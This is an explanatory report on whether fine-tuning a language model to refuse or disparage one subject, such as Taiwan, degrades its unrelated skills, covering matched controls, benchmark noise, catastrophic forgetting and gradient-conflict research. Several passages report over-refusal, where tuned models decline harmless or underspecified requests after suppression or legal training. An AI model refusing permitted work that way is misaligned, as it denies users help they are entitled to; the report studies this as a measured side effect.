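# Does Training a Language Model to Refuse or Disparage One Subject Harm Its Other Skills?

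## What it means for topic suppression to harm other skills

Topic suppression is training that makes a language model refuse, evade or give a scripted answer on a chosen subject. A language model is a neural network that produces text a fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then use far fewer examples to adjust how it behaves. Most developers use this later stage to stop the model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Some models also avoid political subjects. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) documented this in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the paper's examples, R1 answers a question about Taiwan's independence movement with a set statement that Taiwan belongs to China, and it apologizes and refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square.

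Topic suppression harms a model's other skills if training it to refuse or disparage one subject makes it worse at unrelated work. Suppose a model solves 77 of 100 algebra problems, and a developer then trains it to decline every question about Taiwan. No training example mentions algebra, but the training changes the model's numerical weights, which it uses for both subjects. Afterwards it may solve 70, 77 or 80 of the problems. If it solves 70, the developer would still need to find out how much of the drop came from the refusals, because training on almost any narrow material can weaken some of a model's other skills.

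### How a model learns to avoid a subject

Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In its plainest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and writes the wanted answer to each. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that the model gives each successive token (a word or part of a word) of that answer a higher probability. In symbols, it minimises

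loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t of the wanted answer. If every x is a question about Taiwan and every answer is the same apology, the loss falls as the model comes to apologise. Nothing in the formula refers to algebra, so the loss can go on falling while the algebra score falls too.

In preference training, the developer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks one as preferred, which for a suppressed subject would be the refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, minimises −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]), where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

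Either method can adjust all the weights or only a few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices B and A, and the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). The rank is the number of columns in B. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while its two LoRA matrices at rank 16 have about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. QLoRA also stores the fixed weights at low precision to save memory. Because the model uses the sum of the original and added weights for every answer, fixing the original ones does not guarantee that the model keeps its old skills.

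Several of the models in this field are reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Much of their accuracy on hard mathematics depends on this trace, so training that shortens or removes it could lower their scores without erasing any mathematical knowledge.

A developer can also use disparagement training, which teaches the model to describe a chosen subject in negative terms instead of refusing to discuss it. Refusal examples are short and nearly identical, and they train the model to stop. Disparaging examples are full-length answers, and the model might carry their hostility or habit of slanting the facts over to other subjects.

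### The matched control

Machine learning has a name for training on one thing that damages performance on another: negative transfer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace its study to 2005, when Rosenstein and colleagues concluded from experiments that transfer "may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar". The survey takes over a definition by Wang and colleagues that compares two runs of one algorithm. The first run uses some extra data S together with the data T for the task of interest, and the second drops S and keeps T. If θ is the algorithm and ε the resulting error rate on the task of interest, then

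negative transfer gap = ε(θ(S, T)) − ε(θ(∅, T)),

and negative transfer has occurred when the gap is positive. For topic suppression, S is the set of suppression examples and T is whatever else the developer trains on. An error rate is one minus an accuracy, so the same quantity is a difference between two scores:

negative transfer = score of the matched control − score of the suppressed model.

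The matched control is a model that the researcher fine-tunes in the same way and on the same amount of data, but without the suppression examples. (Wang's definition simply drops S, which leaves the second run with less data. A matched control puts neutral examples in the gap.)

Many studies compare the suppressed model only with the original model before any fine-tuning. Two hypothetical cases show how this comparison misleads. In one, the developer mixes the refusals into a set of worked mathematics solutions, and in the other, the developer mixes them into a set of customer-service chats.

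| Invented case | Original | Matched control | Suppressed model | Change from original | Negative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals among worked solutions | 70 | 79 | 74 | +4 | 5 |
| Refusals among service chats | 70 | 64 | 63 | −7 | 1 |

Against the original, the model trained on worked solutions seems to have gained from its training, and the one trained on service chats seems badly damaged. The matched control reverses the judgement. The refusals cost the mathematics model five of the nine points it would otherwise have gained, while the service model lost nearly everything to the chats. The arithmetic behind this is an identity:

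original − suppressed = (original − control) + (control − suppressed).

The difference in score between the original model and the control is the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be an improvement. The difference between the control and the suppressed model is the negative transfer. A study without a control reports only the sum of the two. The reversal shown with invented numbers also occurred in the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues, where the suppressed model scored higher than the original on a mathematics test but lower than the control.

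It is hard to match a control model's training to that of a model trained to refuse. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a project on models for industrial procurement, compared two models trained on identical prompts, one with the original answers and one with a teacher model's answers. The paper acknowledges that because the teacher's answers had different lengths, the two models did not receive the same number of training tokens or the same computation. The problem is worse with refusals. A refusal may run to twenty tokens and a worked solution to thousands, so a control with the same number of examples can still get far more training. The subject of the control's examples also matters. Ordinary factual answers about Taiwan would isolate the effect of refusing, whereas general chat would mix that effect with the effect of seeing Taiwan in the training data at all.

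An older, overlapping term is *alignment tax*, the loss of general ability that follows training for safety or other desired behaviour. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. The original sense was broader than lower test scores, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also counts extra developer time and computation. In the narrower sense now common in experiments, the term usually means the whole difference in test scores between the original model and the trained one, which combines the two quantities that the identity separates.

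### Three harms that need different tests

"Getting worse at other things" can mean at least three things, and a model may suffer one without the others.

- **Lost skill on unrelated tasks.** The model makes more mistakes on quadratic equations that mention no place at all. One proposed cause is gradient conflict, in which the weight changes that help one task point against those that help another.
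- **Lost skill when the subject comes up in passing.** A problem asks when a train from Taipei will overtake a slower one, and the model declines to answer, or answers wrongly, although it solves the same problem about Lima.
- **Changed behaviour elsewhere, or spillover.** The model begins to decline questions about Hong Kong, gives curter answers in general, or takes a hostile tone. Over-refusal belongs here: the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles one that it learned to refuse.

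Standard mathematics and science tests measure lost skill on unrelated tasks. They almost never detect harm caused by a passing mention of the suppressed subject, because a set of a few hundred competition problems may not mention Taiwan once. To detect that harm, a researcher has to write the same problem with and without the suppressed subject and compare the results. Measuring spillover requires another method, such as counting refusals on ordinary requests.

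A single score also combines the harms, because a test marks a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model declines a share r of the problems and solves a share a of those it attempts, its accuracy is (1 − r) × a. With a = 0.80 and r = 0.04, the score drops from 80% to 76.8%. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that the model had become worse at mathematics, even though it still solves 80% of the problems it attempts.

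Answer format can mislead in a similar way. *CRMA* (2026) trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on five subject areas in turn and then tested it on school mathematics. Standard scoring programs look for four hash signs before the final answer. The tuned model never wrote them in 1,319 problems, and a simple substitute program picked up numbers from the middle of the working. Such a score can fall without any loss of skill, so the answers need checking before a lower score is taken as evidence of one.

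### The benchmarks and their sampling error

Five tests recur in this field. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and each year's two exams together make up one test. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH500 consists of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to medicine. The tests differ greatly in size. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) lists 30 problems for AIME 2024 and 500 for MATH500, and *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) lists 14,042 questions for the full MMLU test.

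A score on such a test is an estimate, since other questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. For a model with true accuracy p and a test of n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest at p = 0.5, the value used here:

| Benchmark | Questions | Worth of one question | Standard error at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |
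| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 1.4 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.007 points | 0.4 points |

Negative transfer is a difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score. On AIME it is about 13 points, so two equally good models could easily score 20 points apart. On MATH500, with both models near 80 percent, chance will often produce differences of up to 5 points.

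The researcher can get a smaller standard error by comparing the models question by question, since both take the same test. Let b be the number of questions that only the control solves and c the number that only the suppressed model solves. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Suppose that b is 30 and c is 15 on MATH500. The suppressed model is then 3 points worse, with a standard error of 1.3 points instead of roughly 2.5, so a difference that looked like noise becomes fairly good evidence of harm. This calculation needs the individual answers, which a table of total scores does not contain.

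Scores also vary by chance because language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same model gives different answers on different runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models twenty times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with AIME and another small competition test the worst affected. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the average of eight attempts at each AIME problem still had a standard deviation of 2 points, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that two averages of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ by 5 to 10 points. More runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, says that a three-point gain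 from a single run is usually noise, so a three-point loss should be treated the same way.

Fine-tuning is also random, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA weights vary, so a careful study would train several suppressed models and several controls. Such care is uncommon in the wider literature. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Saturation matters less for the small open models in most suppression experiments, but a modest loss of skill may not show on a test that is too easy for the model.

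### What narrow fine-tuning costs by itself

A model can lose other skills even when its new training data contain nothing forbidden, hostile or false. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to earlier work summarised in *Industrial-Instruction*, forgetting worsens as training continues, and LoRA tends to preserve other skills better than full fine-tuning but usually teaches the new task less well.

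Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, supply a clear case. They fine-tuned models to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The data came from 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants and contained 10.7 million choices, such as which of two gambles a person took. Training used LoRA, and the models in question had rank 16 and went through the data once. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss. The tuned models predicted human choices much better than before. Their GSM8K accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as follows:

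| Model | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.12 |
| Llama 1B | −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.00 |
| Llama 8B | −0.10 |

Training to predict gambles lowered the smallest Qwen model's score in school arithmetic by 25 percentage points. Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models can hold both abilities, while smaller ones must lose some of one to gain the other. The figures fit that idea only loosely, since the 8B model (8 billion weights) lost more than three times as much as the 4B one. None of the changes on MMLU was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the training did no harm there. One change was a fall of 9 points, and for that to be insignificant the standard error must exceed 4 points, which suggests a sample of a few hundred questions rather than the full 14,042.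 The tuned models were also compared only with the untuned ones, so the losses measure the total effect of this training, and training on a different text of the same length might have done as much damage.

Even training on mathematics can lower a model's scores, including its score in mathematics. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small collection of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores fell in all fourteen subject groups. Engineering fell most, by 12 percent, followed by physics and chemistry with more than 5 percent each. Mathematics fell by 0.9 percent.

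The loss in other skills varies too much for a standard deduction. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities, including following instructions and understanding several languages. Such losses can make a model fail at a task it has otherwise mastered, for example by giving a correct solution in capitals when the user asked for lowercase only. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much smaller losses. It used QLoRA to teach Qwen3-8B a specialised language for symbolic algebra, training a number of weights equal to about 0.5 percent of the model's total. MMLU fell by 2.6 points, GSM8K by 1.5 and HumanEval, a programming test, by 0.6. Only the MMLU loss, measured on more than 9,000 questions, clearly exceeds sampling error. The GSM8K loss amounts to three problems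 in a sample of 200, and the HumanEval loss to one problem out of 164.

A five-point drop from the original model's score after suppression training is not unusual, because training on harmless data also produces losses of that size and much larger ones.

### What accuracy tests miss

All the scores so far count right answers, but a model can keep its share of right answers and still become less useful. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes, drawing on 28 existing benchmarks. It sorts the results into three groups: what a model can do under good conditions (knowledge, reasoning, robustness to rephrasing or another language), what it does by default (whether it answers, at what length, with what formatting), and how reliably it carries out instructions (formats, tools, long conversations, citations). Each result is a percentage change from the same model before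 fine-tuning.

Thede and colleagues applied these measurements to seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families after training on legal and medical material. After legal training, the performance of the largest model, an 80B Qwen, fell by 16.4 percent across languages, even though its MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4 percent and its score on a standard test of instruction-following rose by 0.7 percent. Someone who checked only the two scores that rose would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

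Supervised fine-tuning did far more of this damage than preference training, with an average loss of 12.7 percent on matched data compared with under 3 percent for DPO. Length and style changed most. On the legal data, supervised fine-tuning cut verbosity by 36 percent in the Llama models and 39 percent in the Gemma models, and the Llama models wrote 14 percent fewer reasoning steps. Because supervised fine-tuning can itself shorten answers, short answers from a suppressed model are poor evidence that refusals taught it to be brief.

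One experiment, which comes close to a matched control, replaced the legal material with the same amount of general instruction data from Tulu 3, a public collection, and kept everything else the same. Some abilities suffered less and others more, with no consistent advantage for the general data. The legal content itself was therefore not the main cause of the losses, although finer properties of the examples may have been.

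Refusals also increased, although the training was meant to improve legal competence, not to suppress a subject. After supervised fine-tuning, when a task left out necessary information, Llama models attempted it 17.5 percent less often and Gemma models 54.9 percent less often, because they refused more. A researcher would look for the same over-refusal after topic suppression. If a Gemma model trained to avoid Taiwan also declined vague requests about other things, the researcher would have to subtract the refusals that ordinary legal training produces before attributing the rest to topic suppression.

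## How training on one task damages another, and whether gradient conflict predicts it

Training a model to refuse questions about Taiwan changes weights that it also uses to solve equations. The usual theory of whether this change will help or harm its equation solving is based on gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower the loss, a training algorithm moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

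### What one training step does to another skill

Let L be the model's loss on mathematics problems and m the gradient of that loss. Let s be the gradient of the loss on the suppression examples. One step of plain gradient descent on those examples, with step size η, changes the weights from w to w − ηs. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a flat slope near w, gives the effect on mathematics:

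L(w − ηs) ≈ L(w) − η(m · s).

The dot product m · s multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, a step towards refusing questions about Taiwan also lowers the mathematics loss. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on mathematics. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the mathematics loss rises. Many researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients to get the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. The cosine measures only direction, but the damage also depends on the gradients' lengths.

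A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose its mathematics loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²) and its weights are (3, 4), so the loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (3, 4). The table shows one step of size 0.01 along each of three possible suppression gradients, all of length 5.

| Suppression gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), agreeing | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 | −0.23875 |
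| (4, −3), orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.00125 |
| (−4, −3), opposed | −24 | −0.96 | +0.24 | +0.24125 |

The prediction is off by 0.00125 each time. The error comes from the curvature of the loss surface. The next term of the expansion, ½η²(sᵀHs), accounts for this curvature, where H is the matrix of second derivatives.

The matched control also takes training steps, along the gradient c of its neutral examples. Subtracting one expansion from the other shows that a suppression step leaves the mathematics loss higher than a control step does by about η(m · c − m · s). Negative transfer therefore requires the refusals to agree with mathematics less than the neutral examples do (m · s < m · c), and conflict between refusals and mathematics is not enough to produce it.

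### Training together and training in sequence

A developer can mix refusals with mathematics problems and train on both at once. Each step then uses the sum of the two gradients, and the mathematics loss changes by about −η(|m|² + m · s). The squared length |m|² is never negative, so the mathematics examples' own contribution never raises their loss. With the opposed gradients from the table, |m|² is 25 and m · s is −24. The loss falls by 0.01 in a step, 25 times less than the 0.25 it would fall with mathematics problems alone. If the suppression gradient were twice as long, the loss would rise by 0.23.

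Topic suppression training usually comes after the model has learned mathematics, and its data may not include any mathematics. If it doesn't, the squared term disappears, and nothing in the training reverses a rise in the mathematics loss. Catastrophic forgetting occurs under these conditions.

The first-order prediction becomes much less reliable over many steps. Suppose the suppression gradient in the two-weight model stays at (4, −3), at right angles to the initial mathematics gradient, for a hundred steps of size 0.01. The formula, applied once at the start, predicts no change in the mathematics loss, but the weights move from (3, 4) to (−1, 7) and the loss doubles from 12.5 to 25.

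The problem is worse for well-learned skills. The loss on such a skill is close to a minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and the first-order term starts small. Near a minimum, the curvature term can only raise the loss, whichever way the weights move. A model could therefore lose some of its mathematical ability through training that showed no gradient conflict at the start.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The resulting step can point in a different direction from the current gradient, so *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) compares each loss gradient with the weight change that the optimiser produced, and adds up the effects along the path between the starting and final weights.

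In a simple enough system, gradient conflict and forgetting do rise together. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated electrical networks on one task and then on a second, which ranged from identical to the first to its exact opposite. When the tasks were identical, the gradients aligned and the network forgot nothing, whereas opposite targets for the same inputs produced opposite gradients and the most forgetting. Even in these networks, the paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic, not a complete theory of forgetting.

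### Early attempts to measure and remove conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a direct remedy called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Before each step, the algorithm computes one gradient per task and checks every pair. If the dot product of gᵢ and gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ.

This removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ and keeps the rest. The algorithm repeats this for the other tasks in random order, does the same for every task's gradient, and sums the results. It does not change gradients that don't conflict.

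A step along the plain sum of the mathematics gradient (3, 4) and the doubled suppression gradient (−8, −6) raised the mathematics loss by 0.23. Projection changes the mathematics gradient to (−0.84, 1.12) and the suppression gradient to (−2.24, 1.68). A step along the sum of the projected gradients lowers the mathematics loss by about 0.02 and also lowers the suppression loss.

Yu and colleagues expected gradient conflict to cause trouble when one gradient was also much longer than the other and the curvature was high. Conflict alone was not harmful, in their view, because the average of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the combined loss. But when one gradient is much longer, it dominates the step, and high curvature makes that step help the dominant task less and harm the other more than one would predict from the gradients. They proved that a step with their method,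 PCGrad, gives a lower combined loss than an ordinary step if the conflict, the difference in length, the curvature and the step size are all large enough. On a set of robot-control tasks, PCGrad raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objected that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also noted that PCGrad works well only when tasks are ordered randomly, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always correct. Safety training has still adopted the idea: *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) and *SAVeR²* (2026) use projections to protect general ability, though the guarantee holds only to first order.

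Other researchers measured which tasks help each other, rather than comparing gradients. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) used about 4 million images from 3D scans of some 600 buildings. They trained a network on every possible combination of five vision tasks, including labelling objects, estimating depth and detecting edges. They then compared each two-task network with two half-sized networks, each trained on one of the tasks.

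The effect of one task on another often differed from the reverse effect. In a small network, edge detection was 34.6 percent worse when trained with object labelling, while object labelling was 3.1 percent better when trained with edge detection. In a larger network, training with object labelling made edge detection 27.8 percent better. Across all the pairs, results from the small network had almost no correlation with results from the larger one (r = 0.08) or with an earlier measure of how well learning one task prepares a network for another (r = −0.12). Depth and surface orientation, both properties of three-dimensional shape, scored highest on that measure. But when the small network learned them together, its depth estimates were 2.5 percent better and its surface orientation estimates were 3.6 percent worse.

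The first-order formula cannot produce this asymmetry, because m · s equals s · m. If equal steps on either task change the other's loss by different amounts, the difference must come from curvature or from later steps. Accuracy can also respond differently from loss. Language models show the same asymmetry. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of task types. In two model families, it found pairs of tasks that helped in one direction and hurt in the other. Its results were more stable than those of Standley and colleagues. The pattern of help and harm persisted across a 53-fold range of model sizes but changed when the training text did.

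*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes an upside-down U relation between task similarity and forgetting, with tasks of intermediate similarity interfering most. These tasks share features, the internal patterns that the network uses to represent its inputs, but need them in different forms. Very similar tasks interfere little because they need the same features in the same form, and very different tasks interfere little because they use separate features. This qualifies the idea that dissimilar tasks do the most harm, including the claim by Zhang and colleagues, in their survey, that the divergence between two sources of data is arguably the root of negative transfer.

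### Where conflict failed to predict harm

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in *ForkMerge* using DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They started with an image classifier, ResNet-18, pretrained on photographs. The target task was classifying paintings in one experiment and quick sketches in another, and the remaining styles together served as the extra task. They took a model from the middle of training, trained it for one step on both tasks with a chosen weight on the extra task, and measured the change in accuracy on held-out images. They repeated this from the same starting point with different weights on the extra task, then compared the gain or loss with the cosine between the two tasks' gradients.

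Gradient conflict and harm were not strongly correlated, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the extra images with a penalty on large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental patterns in its training data. The penalty's gradient also conflicted with the target task's, yet the penalty could improve accuracy on new images. They argue that a conflicting task slows the fitting of the training examples, which can reduce overfitting.

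The effect depended instead on whether the extra images made the training data more or less like the test data. For paintings, a small weight on the other styles brought the two closer and helped, while a large weight did harm. For sketches, every weight tested did harm. However, the effect of a single training step may not match that of a complete training run.

In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) did full training runs of Google's T5 language model on two collections of language tasks. They used eight tasks from GLUE, such as judging grammar and sentiment, and nine from DecaNLP, including translation and summarisation. One version of the model had a separate output layer for each task, while the other shared all its weights and wrote every answer as text. Joint training lowered the average score on GLUE by about 2 points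 and raised it on DecaNLP by 4 to 6, with similar results for both versions.

The versions differed in one kind of conflict, the variation in gradient length between tasks. The version with separate layers had less of this variation on GLUE and more on DecaNLP, but this made no visible difference to negative transfer. Gradient direction did not predict the results either. When Mueller and colleagues removed the short prompts that told the model which GLUE task it was doing, the gradients conflicted slightly less towards the end of training, but scores fell on every task, including a drop from 68.5 to 51.0 on one inference test. These comparisons average the conflict over all tasks in a run, so they could miss a relationship between conflict and negative transfer in individual pairs of tasks.

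In a later paper, *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) avoided that problem by following single tasks. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 tasks of five categories each. They trained each of three target tasks with randomly chosen sets of others, for 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. At each pass through the data, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient, averaged over 200 batches.

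More gradient conflict was associated with rougher training, including sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. Accuracy at recognising fish was highest with the set of companion tasks that had the most conflict. PCGrad raised accuracy on some of four CIFAR-100 tasks and lowered it on others, and it left all four with a higher training loss than ordinary joint training did.

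The same study also shows that training loss is a poor guide in this setting, because models that fitted their training images equally well differed in accuracy on new images. The researchers split a set of clothing images into two halves and trained a model on both. Adding the second half raised test accuracy when it kept its original labels and lowered it when the labels were shuffled. In both cases the difference appeared early, at a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the final one, and persisted.

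These results are strong evidence against the claim that conflict in general causes negative transfer, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that matters for topic suppression. In most of these experiments the network was still learning the target task, so conflict could help by preventing overfitting. A language model trained to refuse questions about Taiwan can already do algebra, and if the suppression data contain no algebra, there is no overfitting on algebra for conflict to prevent.

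### Forgotten answers in language models

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the first-order formula in that setting. They gave several small Qwen and Llama models a set of questions, labeled the ones each model answered correctly as "mastered", and trained the model on the ones it got wrong. Before judging the damage, they computed the dot product between the gradient of each mastered question and that of the training questions. They set aside the mastered questions with a positive dot product and formed two groups from the rest, the third with the most negative values and the third with the values closest to zero.

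On MMLU, Qwen 1.5B forgot 137 answers in the strong-conflict group and 4 in the weak-conflict group. Some other results, including the least favourable one, were as follows (MedQA contains medical questions and ARC-C contains science questions):

| Model and test | Forgotten, weak conflict | Forgotten, strong conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 4 (1.4%) | 137 (48.9%) |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 3 (0.9%) | 120 (36.0%) |
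| Qwen 1.5B, MedQA | 37 (20.6%) | 113 (62.8%) |
| Llama 1B, ARC-C | 6 (6.6%) | 91 (100%) |
| Llama 3B, MedQA | 28 (11.1%) | 32 (12.6%) |

The percentages imply about 280 questions in each MMLU group for Qwen 1.5B, so the dot product was negative for roughly 840 of the 880 or so questions the model had mastered. The new training therefore conflicted with nearly every answer the model knew, but the model kept almost four in five of them. This made the sign of the dot product nearly useless for predicting which answers the model would lose, while its size was informative.

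Gradient size also depends on the model's confidence, which weakens the case for conflict as the cause. A question on which the model is unsure usually has a large gradient, because the loss −log p changes quickly when p is low. Ranking by dot product therefore puts such questions near the top even if their gradients don't point in an unusual direction, and the model can easily lose a barely correct answer under any training. Comparing questions on which the model is equally confident would show whether conflict or low confidence explains the damage.

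Yang and colleagues also split the dot product into the contribution of each weight and froze every weight whose contribution was negative. Qwen 1.5B then learned 168 new MMLU answers, the same number as with ordinary training, but forgot none, whereas ordinary training made it forget 188. This intervention is stronger evidence that the direction of the weight changes matters. However, the method used the mastered questions themselves to choose which weights to freeze, so the result shows that a developer can protect known answers, but not that freezing the same weights would protect a skill in general.

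These findings are compatible with those of Mueller and colleagues. Yang and colleagues computed gradients on particular questions and then checked whether the model still answered those same questions, while the image experiments measured how well a network did on examples it had never seen. Gradient conflict can predict whether a model will still answer specific questions without predicting how well it will do on new examples.

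### Conflict hidden inside the model

An overall measurement can look harmless because it adds together contributions of opposite sign. For Qwen 1.5B on MMLU, 52.3 percent of the weights pushed towards forgetting and contributed −1,851 to the dot product. The rest contributed +692, for a total of −1,159. In another model, the two sums could nearly cancel even if the gradients conflicted strongly in parts of the network.

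*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that during joint reinforcement learning on mathematics and question answering, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients stayed close to zero over the whole model, but the mathematics score later dropped. The gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others. Similarly, *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports interference between reasoning and tool use although their gradients were nearly at right angles.

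"Close to zero" is also hard to interpret in a model with so many weights. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.00003 for 1.5 billion weights. A cosine of −0.01 would look like zero on a chart but be several hundred times that size. Real gradients are not random directions, so this is only a rough guide. The length of the gradients also matters, and cosine ignores it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), choosing training examples with moderate gradients cut the total interference between successive tasks on Qwen3-4B from 37.1 to 8.5 percent.

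Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for interference in the parts of a model that two tasks share. To find the 400 most important internal connections for each task, they used attribution patching, which estimates how much an answer would change if one connection carried the signal from a corrupted prompt instead of the real one. They then fine-tuned four models, from 124 million to 7 billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, and tested each on a different kind of task. Across 24 pairs of tasks, performance fell further when the two tasks' important parts overlapped more.

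The researchers froze the shared parts and repeated the training to test whether those parts caused the loss. Performance on the second task was 2 to 84 percent better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases they report. They report no comparison with a run that froze the same number of randomly chosen parts. Freezing any part of a model limits how far it can change, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to sharing.

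When two tasks share parts of a model, training on one can help or harm the other. Training Llama-3.2-1B on restaurant and business reviews raised its score on film reviews by 52 percent, with an overlap of about 40 percent. The same training cut its score on a reading test by 82 percent, with an overlap of only 27 percent. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on what each task requires from the shared parts.

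### Model size and the limits of prediction

Larger models may have more capacity to keep tasks separate. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights from scratch and included a rare artificial task in which the model had to compare the order of two tokens. In one experiment, they added 100 examples of this task every 100 batches. In the neurons most involved in the task, they measured how much of the gradient from ordinary text pointed in the direction of the rare task's gradient.

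In a model with 20 million weights, the cosine averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with 1 billion weights, it averaged less than 0.0001. The larger model also retained more of the rare task between insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model learning its common tasks so well that their gradients are too small to overwrite what it has learned about rare ones.

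Fine-tuning results are less orderly, as the uneven losses among Oh and Gobet's Qwen models showed. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training made Qwen forget 21.4 percent of its mastered MMLU answers at 1.5B, 13.0 percent at 3B and 17.5 percent at 7B. Larger models seem to forget less on the whole, but these figures are no reason to assume that a 70B model is safe from forgetting.

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of how well gradients predict forgetting. Su and Zhang started with models of 0.6B to 14B parameters that knew a set of facts, invented or real, and then trained them on other facts. For each of 64 protected facts, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. The model has forgotten a fact when its margin falls below zero.

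They nudged the weights in eight directions during a reference run and measured how each nudge changed the later margins. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new nudges almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on. The linear model's accuracy also depended on using plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effects were no longer proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

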